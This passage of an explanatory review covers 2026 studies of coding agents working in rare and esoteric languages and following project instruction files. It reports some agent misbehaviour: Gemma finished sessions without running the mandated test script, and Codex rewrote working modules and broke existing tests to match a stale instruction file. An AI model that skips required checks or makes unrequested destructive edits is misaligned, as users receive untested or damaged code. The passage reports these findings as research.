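Go also came last in *SWE-Trail* (2026), which breaks down SWE-bench Multilingual by language, but the two results probably come from the same 42 tasks. GPT-5.5's Go score of 61.9 percent corresponds to 26 out of 42, and its scores in Rust, Java, Ruby and PHP also match the task counts in *SWE-Trail*. A few difficult repositories could account for both results, so they don't establish that models write Go badly.

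Other benchmarks from the second half of 2026 rank the languages differently:

- In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), average success ranged from 12.7 percent in JavaScript to 37.1 percent in Java, with Python in between.
- In *Active-SWE* (2026), some models did better in PHP and Java than in Python.
- In *LoLBench* (2026), which consists of large development tasks, agents did best in Python, C, C++ and Rust.

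The harness can matter more than any of these differences. Opus 5 solved 32 percent of LoLBench's Python tasks in Claude Code and 8 percent in another harness, OpenCode.

Python still seems to have an advantage when agents write tests. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, gave agents a bug report and asked for tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. Python scored above the average for all eight languages in each of the 12 combinations of model and harness:

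| Model and harness | All eight languages | Python | TypeScript | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 65.3% | 82.5% | 66.7% | 71.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 56.5% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 57.8% | 45.0% |

Part of this advantage may come from easier tasks. In the full collection, developers changed an average of 24 lines to write the tests for a Python bug, compared with 79 in Java and 294 in C++. Kusama and colleagues suggest that the size of the C++ tasks may help explain the low scores there. Scores were also higher in TypeScript than in Python in five of the 12 combinations, including the one with GPT-6 Astra.

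*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) similarly found that all eleven models scored highest in Python on its measure of foresight about bugs. The combined rates were 19.1 percent for Python, 13.4 for Go, 11.0 for TypeScript and 7.6 for JavaScript, though most of the JavaScript tasks came from one repository.

The languages in these results are all much more widely used than OCaml or Erlang, so a model that scores 96.6 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual could still write OCaml badly. Repository tasks also include existing code in the right language, which a model can imitate, while an agent that starts in an empty directory has to rely more on what it learned in training.

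### Esoteric languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested models on languages with extremely little public code. Esoteric languages are ones that people design as jokes, puzzles or experiments, with no practical use in mind. Developers have little reason to train models on them, and public code is scarce. GitHub lists 684,596 repositories under the topic "python", which is about 340 times as many as for the most common of the five esoteric languages and over 60,000 times as many as for the rarest:

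| Language | How it works | GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a long tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Instructions sit on a grid, and execution can move in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Programs consist of functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
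| Shakespeare | Programs take the form of a play, with characters who hold values | 11 | 2.5% |

The benchmark has 80 problems in four groups of 20, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six of a problem's tests. The problems themselves are not too hard for the best models, which solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript.

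The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation of the language, and Sharma and Chopra compared five strategies:

1. Zero-shot: the model saw only the documentation and the problem.
2. Few-shot: it also saw three solved examples.
3. Self-scaffolding: it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output and error messages.
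4. Textual self-scaffolding: a second copy of the model also commented on each failure.
5. ReAct pipeline: separate steps planned the algorithm, wrote the code and criticised the result.

The model wrote the esoteric code itself in all five, without tools of its own. (The next section covers agents with tools, which Sharma and colleagues tested on the same benchmark.)

The highest score for any combination of model, language and strategy was 11.2 percent, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with self-scaffolding. It solved nine problems, all from the easiest group, compared with two when given only documentation.

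The paper reports an average gain of 0.8 percentage points from the three solved examples, but the scores it lists for each model and language give a gain of only about 0.25 points. Both are too small to distinguish from chance. Eight independent tries per problem didn't help much either, with a best result of 8.8 percent. Comments from a second model didn't improve results beyond what the interpreter's own messages achieved. These results suggest that when a model barely knows a language, seeing what its program does when it runs helps most, but only a little.

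#### Two kinds of failure

The models failed in two ways, depending on the language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 percent of GPT-5.4's zero-shot programs had syntax errors and never ran. In Shakespeare, for example, characters spoke before the program had introduced them. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20 percent had syntax errors. More commonly, programs in these two languages ran but printed the wrong answer, often because of a small slip such as moving one cell too far along the tape.

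An agent is probably more likely to recover when its program runs but prints the wrong number than when the interpreter rejects the program at the first character. The model can compare a wrong number with the expected output, but it learns much less from a rejection about how to write the rest of the program.

### Rare, or hard by design?

These languages are also designed to be difficult, so low scores in them may have little to do with rarity. Brainfuck has no variables, functions or numbers, and people find it hard too. Sharma and Chopra call exotic syntax the more important reason for the dataset's difficulty when they describe it, but in an appendix they argue that the results fit rarity better. They acknowledge that they have no causal test.

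According to the appendix, difficulty alone doesn't push models' scores down to single digits, because models have solved Olympiad mathematics problems and made discoveries in algorithms. Those achievements show that models can solve hard problems, which the perfect Python scores had already shown for these 80, but not that models can express a solution in a deliberately awkward language, however much of it they have read.

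One author solved most of the problems using only the same documentation and an interpreter, so most of the tasks are possible. But a person who can experiment for hours has a large advantage over a model limited to five revisions.

Comparing the five languages doesn't settle whether rarity determines the scores, because the result depends on one doubtful repository count. If rarity were decisive, languages with fewer repositories should score lower, but the rank correlation between the two columns in the table is only 0.1. Whitespace scored zero despite having more repositories than Befunge-98, which scored best. However, the Whitespace count comes from the GitHub topic "whitespace", which people may also attach to tools that clean up spaces in text files. If Whitespace were really the rarest of the five, the correlation would rise to 0.8.

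Models seem to pick up a rare language from a prompt much more easily when it resembles one they know. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 experiment by Wang, Amjith and colleagues with Pyth, a rare language derived from Python, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. That 14-point gain is far larger than any gain from examples in the five esoteric languages.

Erlang and Racket were designed for practical work, but DeepSeek-V3 scored more than 50 points lower in both than in Python, so a model can struggle with a language that isn't deliberately awkward. Part of the drop could be because both languages, like OCaml, encourage a functional style that differs from most Python code.

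Researchers could test the effect of rarity conclusively by training copies of the same model on different amounts of code in an invented language. The language would stay the same, so any difference in results would come from the amount of training. Until someone does this, the scores of 0 to 11 percent on EsoLang-Bench are best read as results for languages that are both rare and strange. They probably greatly underestimate current models' skill in OCaml, which has far more public code and has ordinary variables, functions and numbers. A later section on training covers Pharo, a dialect of Smalltalk, and languages with practically no public code.

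### When a common language leaks into a rare one

Some errors in a rare language come from habits that would be correct in a common one. This OCaml function should count how many entries in a list of log levels are "ERROR":

```ocaml
let count_errors levels =
  let count = ref 0 in
  List.iter (fun level ->
    if level == "ERROR" then count := !count + 1) levels;
  !count
```

The program compiles, but the function always returns 0 for a list read from a file. In Python, `==` checks whether two strings contain the same text, but in OCaml it checks whether they are the same object in memory. OCaml uses `=` to compare their contents. The meaning (semantics) of Python's `==` has leaked into the OCaml code. If the model had written `count += 1` to increase the counter, Python's syntax would have leaked instead, and the compiler would have rejected the program.

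Syntax leaks are easier for an agent to repair because the compiler reports the line. The mistake with `==` produces no error message, so the agent notices it only by running a test with a known answer. An agent that checks only whether the program compiles could deliver it with the mistake still in it.

EsoLang-Bench contains an extreme case of leakage, in which models carried over a general habit more than any one language. Sharma and Chopra told models to write Whitespace programs using only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models still added English introductions, code-block markers and visible sketches of the algorithm, any of which makes the program invalid. None of the Whitespace programs compiled.

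The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models couldn't output the necessary characters. When they supplied a correct Whitespace program as the start of the text, the models' tokenisers reproduced it exactly. The models therefore failed because they disobeyed the instruction and also lacked skill in the language. A model that had obeyed would probably still have written an incorrect program, since it has seen so few correct ones.

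Error counts can set an upper limit on how often syntax leaks, even when they don't identify individual leaks. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, 73 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Racket programs and 94 percent of its Erlang programs failed to compile, compared with 25 percent in C++. If the C++ rate reflects setup problems that affect all languages equally, up to 48 percent of the Racket programs and 69 percent of the Erlang programs failed for reasons specific to the language. Such failures can also come from missing brackets or invented functions, so the rate of leaked syntax could be far lower.

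These figures don't include leaks of meaning, because the affected programs compile and then give wrong answers. They may also miss some other leakage, because the researchers cleaned the models' responses before submitting them, partly to remove snippets in other languages.

A more direct measurement would check whether each rejected piece of code is valid Python. For leaks of meaning, researchers could choose operators that exist in both languages but behave differently, such as `==`, count how often a model uses them in the Python way, and repeat the count with a one-line reminder in the prompt. If the reminder removed most of the errors, the model had learned the rule but fallen back on a habit; otherwise, it probably couldn't apply the rule even with the reminder.

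## What agents do when told to work in an unfamiliar language

An agent that can run and revise its code may succeed in a language that the same model writes badly in a single answer, or it may turn to Python while working. Two studies from mid-2026 followed agents through whole sessions in which the prompt named the language, so they show both what the agents produced and how they produced it.

### A hundred contest problems in four languages

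Wu and colleagues ran five models on the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 sessions. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three with public weights (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B). Each session ran in mini-SWE-agent and was limited to 40 turns and ten minutes. The prompt named the language, the file to write and the commands to compile and run it. A script, `test.sh`, checked the program against every test. The researchers also supplied a working Dune configuration, so the task was easier than starting an OCaml project from scratch.

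In this table, a problem counts as solved if any version of the program passed all the tests. The last two columns compare the output tokens a model used in OCaml with those it used in Python.

| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml | Token ratio for the same problem | Ratio of average tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 84% | 62% | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| Qwen | 84% | 77% | 1.69 | 1.12 |
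| GLM | 100% | 99% | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Sonnet | 92% | 95% | 1.28 | 0.95 |

The language made little difference to accuracy, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. Some of the percentages seem to leave out sessions that timed out. GLM's 100 percent in Python, for example, corresponds to only 75 solved sessions.

These results also limit how often the agents could have delivered a program in the wrong language. The test script compiled the file as OCaml, so a Python program would have failed every test. GPT-5.5 failed to produce working OCaml in 3 percent of the sessions counted and Sonnet in 5 percent, probably mostly because of ordinary mistakes. But the script would have exposed a wrong language at once, unlike in the earlier `count.py` example.

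### How much more OCaml costs

To compare costs fairly, Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which every problem has its own baseline:

log(output tokens) = baseline for the problem + effect of the language + random error

Raising e to the power of a language's effect gives the ratio of its cost to Python's. For OCaml, this ratio ranged from 1.28 to 1.69 and was statistically significant for all five models. Rust cost slightly more than OCaml for GLM (1.57) and GPT-5.5 (1.36).

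The ratio describes a typical problem, and a user's total token use may be quite different. A few hard problems use most of the tokens, and they take many tokens in every language because the algorithm is the hard part. Averaged over all sessions, GPT-5.5 used only 6 percent more tokens in OCaml than in Python, and Sonnet used 5 percent fewer. For Gemma, the average understates the tokens needed to finish the work, because 51 of its 100 OCaml sessions hit the time or turn limit, compared with 18 in Python.

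OCaml's rarity may explain none of the extra tokens GPT-5.5 used when working in it. GPT-5.5 needed 1.30 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, and the ratio was the same for Java, although public collections hold about as much Java as Python. The increase in both languages may come from having a compiler that rejects programs before they run. Gemma and Qwen used clearly more tokens in OCaml than in Java or Rust, which is more consistent with a lack of skill in OCaml.

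A separate experiment also suggests that strict checking is expensive. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 build a small version of the version-control program Git 20 times in each language. OCaml cost $0.58 on average, about 1.5 times Python's $0.38. Python with a strict type checker cost $0.57, so adding the checker raised the cost almost as much as switching to OCaml. C and Haskell both cost $0.74, although C is far more common.

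Endoh split the task into two phases. Starting from an empty directory, the agent took an average of 81 seconds in OCaml and 33 in Python. When it then added features to its own program, it took 47 seconds in OCaml and 42 in Python. Most of the gap arose in the first phase, when the agent had no existing code to build on, and Endoh thinks setting up project files may account for part of it. This was one small task, and Endoh notes a possible bias from helping to develop Ruby, which was the cheapest language in the test. Still, an agent that joins an existing OCaml project may work almost as fast as it would in Python.

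Output tokens are also only part of the cost, because the harness sends the conversation so far back to the model as input on every turn. Wu and colleagues leave these input tokens out of their ratios because providers can process repeated text cheaply, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents. Gemma's median input rose from about 9,600 tokens in Python to 84,800 in OCaml, while GPT-5.5's rose by only 18 percent.

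The difference in token use can be far larger when a language has little training code. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested Qwen3-Coder in one such language, the general-purpose language Cangjie. The model used about 1,000 tokens per task when it answered directly and 221,000 to 248,000 when it worked as an agent in one harness. Less than 3 percent of the agent's tokens were output, and most of the rest were documentation and earlier turns. When the prompt included a 2,146-token grammar summary and asked for a direct answer, the model used only about 3,300 tokens per task and solved roughly a third of the tasks.

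### Where the tokens went

The number of tokens agents produce when working in OCaml has little to do with the length of their final programs. For the three open models combined, the median final program had 272 tokens in OCaml, 276 in Java, 303 in Rust and 190 in Python. In OCaml, the final program made up less than 5 percent of the tokens the agents produced.

To trace the rest, Wu and colleagues ran the tests on every version of every program, including versions the agent itself never tested. GPT-5 mini then labelled what the agent had been doing between one version and the next, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Four of the twelve labels describe recovery from errors: fixing a known bug, hunting for an unknown one, returning to an earlier version, and struggling with files or the build. Together they made up these shares of the agents' steps:

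| Model | Python | OCaml |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14% | 59% |
| Qwen | 18% | 56% |
| GLM | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 16% |
| Sonnet | 4% | 7% |

For GPT-5.5, problems with files and the build accounted for 10 of the 16 points, even though the Dune configuration already worked. The model seems to have had more trouble with the OCaml toolchain than with the language.

Gemma's difficulty was with OCaml itself. Of its failed OCaml versions, 92 percent had compile-time errors and only 8 percent gave wrong answers, so it rarely got as far as testing its algorithm. On one problem it went through 14 revisions without passing any more tests, and from turn 8 to turn 14 it alternated between byte-for-byte copies of two earlier attempts. Once it identified and fixed the OCaml error, the unchanged algorithm passed every test. Gemma got stuck for at least two versions in a row on 71 percent of the OCaml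 problems, compared with 15 percent of the Python ones.

A rule in the harness might have broken such loops, for example by rejecting any file identical to one that had already failed to compile and showing the earlier error message again.

In Python, Gemma instead wasted tokens by rewriting finished solutions. It solved one problem on its second turn, then kept rewriting the solution until time ran out and never submitted it. This rewriting raised Gemma's token use in Python, so its OCaml-to-Python ratio of 1.44 probably understates how much harder OCaml was for it.

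### Prototyping in Python

The agents also made many detours through Python. Qwen even translated the test script into Python in the session where it spent 12 turns on Python before writing OCaml. GLM spent 11 turns of a Rust session using Python to check mathematical properties against a slow but reliable solution. It then wrote a Rust program that worked immediately, and went back to Python to test it on large inputs. On the same problem in OCaml, Sonnet spent 23 turns on Python experiments, and its first OCaml program passed all 42 tests.

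Wu and colleagues counted these uses of Python only for GPT-5.5 and gave examples for the other four models. GPT-5.5 ran Python on 27 percent of the OCaml problems, 19 percent of the Rust problems and 18 percent of the Java problems. These counts include everything from a quick calculation to a full prototype.

The Java figure suggests that agents use Python only partly to avoid an unfamiliar language, which is the reason the paper gives. Java is familiar to GPT-5.5, yet the model used Python on Java problems about as often as on Rust problems. With 100 problems per language, the gap between 27 and 18 percent could also be due to chance. Most of the cases have a more ordinary explanation, which is that Python can run a short calculation from a single shell command, without a file or a build. The agents did this more on harder problems, where there was more to work out.

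It would help to know how often GPT-5.5 wrote separate throwaway scripts when the answer had to be in Python. If it did so on about 18 percent of those problems too, the scripts would be part of how it solves hard problems in general. If it rarely did, they would have more to do with avoiding the other languages.

### The one test command

The prompt told the agents to test with exactly `./test.sh`, adding "These are the only tests I care about." It also told them to submit as soon as the script passed. These instructions give a rough check on how well the models follow instructions that don't depend on the programming language.

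Gemma completed 44 of its roughly 316 solved sessions without a passing test run, and in 43 of those it never ran the test script. Qwen had only 4 solved sessions without a passing run, and GLM had 7.

Gemma's 44 sessions comprised 20 in Rust, 16 in Python, 5 in OCaml and 3 in Java. These are all sessions that Gemma solved, which may explain why it appears to have followed the instruction better in OCaml than in Python. An OCaml program that nobody tests is unlikely to compile, so many OCaml sessions in which Gemma skipped the tests would have failed and been left out of the count. The figures still show that a model can ignore a plain instruction about tools while working in Python, the language it knows best.

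### Programs that write programs

Sharma and colleagues studied languages far stranger than OCaml. Six agents worked through the 80 EsoLang-Bench problems in each of four esoteric languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Kimi in OpenCode. An agent did all 80 problems in one session and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs locally as often as it liked, but it had only three submissions per problem, and a submission had to pass six hidden tests. These are the problems solved out of 80:

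| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The "xhigh" setting makes GPT-5.4 reason at great length. Without tools, no model had solved more than 9 of the 80 problems in any of these languages. The six agents scored within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects, so those scores would not have predicted how much their results differ here.

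The two strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by hand. They wrote Python programs whose output was code in the requested language, a technique called metaprogramming. A small example shows why this helps. In Brainfuck, `+` and `-` change the number in the current memory cell by one, and `.` prints the character with that number. To print "ERROR", a programmer has to raise the cell to 69 for E, then to 82 for R, and so on, counting every symbol. This Python program does the counting:

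```python
code, value = "", 0
for letter in "ERROR":
    step = ord(letter) - value
    code += "+" * step if step > 0 else "-" * -step
    code += "."
    value = ord(letter)
print(code)
```

The Python script outputs a 93-symbol Brainfuck program that starts with 69 plus signs. An agent can change the word by editing one line of the script instead of recounting symbols to edit the Brainfuck directly.

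The advantage grows quickly as tasks get harder. Brainfuck reads the number 12 as the characters "1" and "2", and a cell can't hold more than 255. To add two integers, a program has to store each digit in its own cell, carry from one digit to the next, handle minus signs, and keep track of the current cell. Opus wrote a Python library, `bflib.py`, to do this bookkeeping and reused it for later problems. One function moved to a given cell, another copied a number without destroying the original, and a third reserved cells for a number's digits and sign.

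#### First resort or last?

Opus wrote the first three programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers. According to the main account, Opus first wrote this program by hand too, in 1,884 bytes, and used Python to generate a new one only after the first failed the hidden tests. The generated program passed and was 24,500 bytes long.

Sharma and colleagues also print excerpts from a session under slightly looser rules, in which events happen in a different order. As soon as Opus read the fourth problem, it wrote "Let me write a Python BF generator to handle this and future problems." Its first generated program passed two of the six tests, and its second, again 24,500 bytes, passed all six. The matching size suggests that both accounts describe the same session. If so, Opus may never have tried the sum by hand, and it had planned to use Python rather than turning to it after a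 failure.

In Whitespace the order isn't in doubt. Opus built a generator before the first problem and used it from its first submission.

### Taking the generator away

To find out how much the generators mattered, the researchers made the two strongest agents write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, Opus then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 instead of 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

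This experiment doesn't show whether agents obey a ban on Python, because they had no way to break it. Sharma and colleagues removed bash and every other tool that could run a generator. They also told the agent in the prompt to write the language directly, and warned that any generator script left in the directory would make the submission fail. A test of obedience would have kept the written ban, left Python available and counted how often the agents used it.

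Without the shell, the agents lost their generators, but they also could no longer write a script to try dozens of inputs at once or work out the expected answers, for instance, so some of the drop may come from weaker testing. Losing the generators still seems to be the main reason, because keeping track of cells by hand is where long Brainfuck programs go wrong.

Even without generators, the agents did far better than models without tools, whose best result in Brainfuck was 5 of 80. The models and settings differ, but running and revising the code evidently helped a lot on its own.

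The evidence on Whitespace is inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues' project page lists it as one of two languages in which agents solve problems without a generator, and reports that the ban barely affected it. But the paper's appendix says that Whitespace programs must come from a generator because ordinary editing tools corrupt them, and describes the one Opus built. If the ban made little difference, Opus didn't need the generator it chose to write.

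Python itself turned out to be replaceable. In another version of the experiment, the prompt allowed generators in only one language:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

Opus's lower score with Rust is probably more than noise, since repeated sessions in the main experiment never differed by more than two problems. But both agents did well when they had to use another familiar language instead of Python. So they usually choose Python more from preference than from need, at least among popular languages. Nobody has tried the same experiment with OCaml as the generator's language.

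### Advice and a helper library

To test whether the weaker agents lacked the idea or the skill to carry it out, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice drawn from Opus's session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, and fix the generator whenever the generated code failed. In a second condition, the agents also got a small library of helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

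| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With library | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely changed the scores. Judging by their logs, this was partly because the weaker agents usually accepted the strategy but built generators that produced faulty code, or patched the generated code by hand, which the advice had told them not to do. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could solve most of the problems when given a library with the difficult parts already written, but Haiku could not.

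For Befunge-98, the library contained no generator code, only a simulator that runs Befunge programs. GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the simulator, up from 15, which is surprising because the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. The simulator may have helped because it was short Python code the agent could read and edit, which gave it an exact description of Befunge's rules in a language it already knew. Unlike the Brainfuck result, the Befunge result doesn't show that borrowing another agent's generator helps.

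This suggests that someone who wants an agent to work in OCaml would do better to add working OCaml code to the project than to write longer instructions. A module that already reads log files and a working `dune` file may help more than a page of advice. But OCaml is much closer to ordinary languages than Brainfuck is, so good advice might help more with OCaml than with Brainfuck.

More attempts didn't make up for the lack of a workable method. As the limit on local runs per problem rose from 3 to unlimited, Opus improved steadily while Haiku stayed near zero. An effective indirect approach can also save tokens. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens Sonnet used, because later problems needed fewer tokens once Opus had built its code.

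### When a detour breaks the instruction

In the main experiments of both studies, the prompts asked for a result in a certain language but did not specify how to produce it, so agents that used Python broke no instruction. Whether this would be acceptable in a real project depends on why the user gave the instruction.

The user most often wants code that their team can build and maintain. Sonnet's 23 turns of Python experiments are harmless by that standard, and probably useful. The experiments revealed a mathematical property that the OCaml program used, and the user could delete every Python file without losing anything.

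A generator is more of a problem, because the code a person would want to change is the Python. Nobody could sensibly maintain Opus's 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck by hand. If an agent generated an OCaml module this way and delivered only the OCaml, the team might get long, repetitive code that shows none of the generator's structure. If it delivered the generator too, the team would also have to maintain a Python program. Either delivery could pass every test and still defeat the purpose of asking for OCaml. Many projects use generated code, but their teams have agreed to it and keep the generator in a language they use.

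Translating a prototype can also introduce bugs, even when the prototype itself is gone. Python's integers can grow without limit, while OCaml's standard integers have 63 bits on most current machines and wrap around without an error when they overflow. The remainder of −7 divided by 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in OCaml. An agent that has tested its algorithm thoroughly in Python may trust a line-by-line translation that behaves differently on large or negative numbers. It should repeat the tests on the OCaml program, as GLM did with its Rust program.

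An agent that uses any Python breaks the instruction if the user has ruled Python out, perhaps to learn whether the OCaml tools are good enough for the job. But "Write this in OCaml" doesn't convey that restriction, so the user has to state it, for example by adding that scratch work and helper scripts must be in OCaml too.

Such a rule would probably hurt results much less in OCaml than it did in Brainfuck. GPT-5.5 ran no Python on 73 percent of its OCaml problems, and on many of the others it could have done the same calculation in OCaml.

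## Controlled tests of project instruction files

In the sessions described so far, the user's prompt named the language. Many projects instead record their tools and conventions in a context file. Researchers can add, remove or reword such a file while keeping the task the same. Trials that do this provide the strongest evidence against the idea that learned preferences generally override instructions, although most of these trials used only Python projects.

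### Tools that the file names

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The test used 138 tasks collected from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written context files, and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python repositories without such files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a model-generated one. It also attempted the 138 tasks once with the developers' own files.

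In the logs, agents generally used the tools that the files named. They ran uv, a newer alternative to Python's usual package manager pip, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used tools specific to one repository, such as the package manager PDM, 2.5 times per task on average when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't.

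These averages allow a rough estimate of override strength. When the file didn't mention uv, agents used it fewer than 0.01 times per task, so they ran it in fewer than 1 percent of tasks and the odds of use were below about 0.01. The paper doesn't report the share of tasks with at least one use when the file did mention uv. If that share was half, the odds rose to 1, an increase of at least about a hundredfold.

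But this estimate compares different repositories, and a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. Agents may then have found uv in the project's other files as well. One sign of this problem in the logs is that agents also ran pytest almost only when the file mentioned it, though they hardly need a file to learn about such a common Python test runner. In a fairer comparison of the same tasks with and without a context file, agents still used uv and repository-specific tools more when they had the file.

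Success rates changed much less than tool use did:

| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made agents take more steps, and the model-written ones raised costs by more than 20 percent. The tests check what the finished code does, so an agent gets the same score whether it installs packages with uv or with pip. The scores therefore don't show whether the agents followed the files.

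*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on three Python repositories. Khatri attributed most of the narrow failures to a lack of skill rather than a lack of information that a context file could supply. In one, the task called for code that renews login tokens before they expire, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure.

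One file in this trial, for the compiler opshin, did seem to change Claude Code's behavior. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per session without the file and 2.44 times with it. This result is only suggestive because it comes from a handful of tasks and an analysis that Khatri did not plan in advance.

Gloaguen and colleagues list their study's restriction to Python as a limitation. They suggest that models may already know so much about Python tools that a context file adds little, and they leave less common languages and toolchains to future work. A file that explains Dune might therefore improve success more than these files did. The trial doesn't show whether agents would follow such a file as readily as they followed a mention of uv.

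### When the file contradicts the code

A context file can also conflict with the code around it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, a file might specify `print` where every module used the `logging` library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice, working from a request that described only what the feature should do.

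Across the two agents, 90.1 percent of 720 choices followed the file, 4.2 percent followed the code, and the rest matched neither. According to Xu and Wu, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) had earlier reported the same behaviour in every trial.

A single line in the context file usually outweighed the prior set by the existing code, even though reading several modules full of `logging` calls should make an agent more likely to write another one. The agents' own preferences can't explain this result, because Xu and Wu tested all 16 kinds of convention in both directions. For example, the file called for `print` in about half of the relevant projects and for `logging` in the other half. An agent that always wrote `logging` would have followed the file about half the time and the code the other half. Since only 4.2 percent of choices followed the code, fixed preferences of this sort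 can account for at most about 8 percent of all choices.

Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices for two kinds of convention, money and configuration. It may have had stronger preferences about these, or it may have avoided writing code that would clash with existing data. Both conventions in each pair were ordinary Python, so the experiment shows that a written rule can easily reverse a mild preference but doesn't test whether it can reverse a strong one.

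#### Why the agents followed the file

Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86 percent of its choices. Codex changed working modules to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those runs it broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu give three causes. Developers often phrase a description of the code as a command, such as "Use print() for progress messages", and it still reads as a command after the code has changed. The harness also presents the instruction file to the model as something to obey, whereas the model sees the code only as tool output, when it opens a source file. Finally, AI developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent.

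Claude Code's harness introduces the project instruction file with a statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex receives no such statement and still followed the file in 94 percent of its choices, so the wording doesn't seem necessary.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The project's own file stayed the same, but the agents' choices changed almost completely:

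| Choices that followed the existing code | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| With the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

No agent rewrote existing modules in the runs with the sentence, and every run passed its tests.

The fix shows that agents will follow the code when told to. It is weaker evidence for the training explanation, because any obedient model should respond to such a sentence, whatever made it prefer the file before. A more direct test would deliver the same outdated rule as a context file and as tool output. If agents followed it much less as tool output, that would show that how the harness delivers the rule matters, as Xu and Wu suggest.

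The sentence also has a drawback for a team that is changing its tools. If a project has always used npm and its developers write "use pnpm" in the context file to begin the move, an agent with the extra sentence may keep using npm because the existing scripts do. Such a team would want the default behaviour, in which the agent follows the file over the scripts.

### Rules that go against a default

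High compliance can be misleading if an agent would have done the same thing without the rule. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of a rule from what the agent would have done anyway. They ran 12 models three times on 60 coding items, each with several turns of user requests and 25 to 35 rules. They scored rules one at a time from the logs and files, which gave 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 rules.

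To identify rules that oppose a model's default behaviour, the researchers ran the tasks on nine models with the rule withheld. A rule counted as opposing the default if at least five of the models acted contrary to it. These runs supplied the label for only 44 percent of the verdicts on such rules. For most of the rest, the researchers relied on their own earlier judgement of what models do by default.

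Every model complied less often with the rules that went against the default. The table gives the results for five of the 12:

| Model | All rules | Rules against the default |
|---|---|---|
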